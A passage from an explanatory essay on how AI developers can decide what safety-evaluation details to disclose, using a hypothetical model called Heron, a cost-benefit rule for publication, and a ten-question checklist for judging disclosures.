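The results should include enough detail to show how uncertain they are. In the novice trial, the Heron group led the others by 25 percentage points. Suppose individual scores in each group had a standard deviation of 25 points, and the developer had defined meaningful help as a gap of at least 15. With twenty people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 41 points, so it is unclear whether the help was meaningful. With a hundred in each and the same average scores, the interval would run from about 18 to 32, entirely above the threshold. A reader who saw only the two averages could not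 judge the biologist's objection.

Removing the name from that objection may not hide who raised it. If the review team had only one biologist, "a biologist objected" would identify them to all their colleagues. The developer could write "a reviewer" instead and ask the biologist to approve the summary, which would also make it harder to weaken the objection.

For safeguards, Charnock and colleagues distinguish training methods that shape a model's behavior from the filters and monitors that catch violations. Describing the training methods will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but describing the filters might. The developer could therefore explain publicly how it trained Heron to refuse dangerous requests while keeping the filter settings private.

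The developer should announce a date for reconsidering the last item. Once every affected company has fixed its filters, publishing the text could help researchers look for similar failures. If one company cannot fix a model that people have downloaded, the developer may have to keep withholding the text and say so at each review.

A developer that can't prepare everything at once could begin with the items that offer a large benefit at little risk. For models in internal use, Charnock and colleagues would start with four subjects: the worrying behaviors the company watches for and how it would respond, how the models' abilities differ from those of public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the company's training systems that a human expert reviews.

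### What the rule leaves out

Under the rule, disclosure has value only for the errors it helps to fix, so if p were zero, the developer would never have to explain anything. But people who might die if Heron's filters fail have a claim to know why the developer thought the risk acceptable, even if its reasoning was perfect. A developer that accepts this claim should publish its reasons by default and use the rule mainly to decide which passages to remove. Shevlane and Dafoe note a similar limit in their own framework, which leaves out benefits such as scientific progress and greater civilian control over research.

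The developer pays c, while the public suffers most of L and H. If the developer counts only its own losses, a small commercial cost can outweigh a large benefit to everyone else. This is another reason to have an outsider check the figures.

Items can be worth more together than apart. Suppose that publishing either Heron's threshold or its score alone gives a d of 0.05, since a reader can't do much with only one. With p still at 0.2 and g at 0.01, each has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 2, so the developer would publish neither. If publishing both raises d to 0.3, the benefit is 6 and the combined cost is 4. Belfield makes a similar point about training runs: outsiders could compare a run's expected length, computing power and data with the abilities the company predicts, and ask about any mismatch. The developer should therefore apply the rule to sensible groups of items as well as to individual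 items.

The prospect of publication may also change p. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A team that knows outsiders will read its test plan may recruit more than forty novices from the start, so the developer would gain even if no outsider found a mistake. Publication could also have the opposite effect if staff respond by writing less down.

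A developer can publish a withheld document later but cannot take back a published one, which favors waiting when g is very uncertain. But silence can also do harm, as the confusion over the cryptography warnings showed, and releasing a model can be just as irreversible as publishing a document. If Heron's developer planned to let people download the weights, it should first disclose enough for outsiders to object, because it could not recall the weights if a reviewer raised a warning a month after the release.

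### A checklist for judging a real disclosure

Most readers will see only a finished document and won't know p, d or g, but they can still check whether it contains what they would need to find a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues turned this check into 28 criteria, each scored as a full point, half a point or nothing. They designed the criteria for sets of test questions, so a trial with human participants, like Heron's, needs further checks. They also warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as readers can see the flaws, so a high score doesn't prove that a model is safe.

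*Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting proposal, adds questions about what never reached the public, such as tests that a company ran on earlier versions of a model and did not report. These questions, which draw on both proposals, cover the main points:

1. Who made the decision, and who could have reversed it?
2. Did the developer set its threshold before it saw the results, and what result would have changed its conclusion?
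3. Did it test the same version of the model that it released, and were the safeguards on or off during the test?
4. How many versions and test runs were there, and did it report them all?
5. How uncertain are the results, and what did the developer compare them with?
6. How long did staff have to interpret the results before the release?
7. Did anyone disagree, and how did the decision-makers answer?
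8. What is missing, and has an outsider who saw it said whether it affects the conclusion?
9. Could the developer block or edit that outsider's report?
10. When will the developer reconsider what it has withheld?
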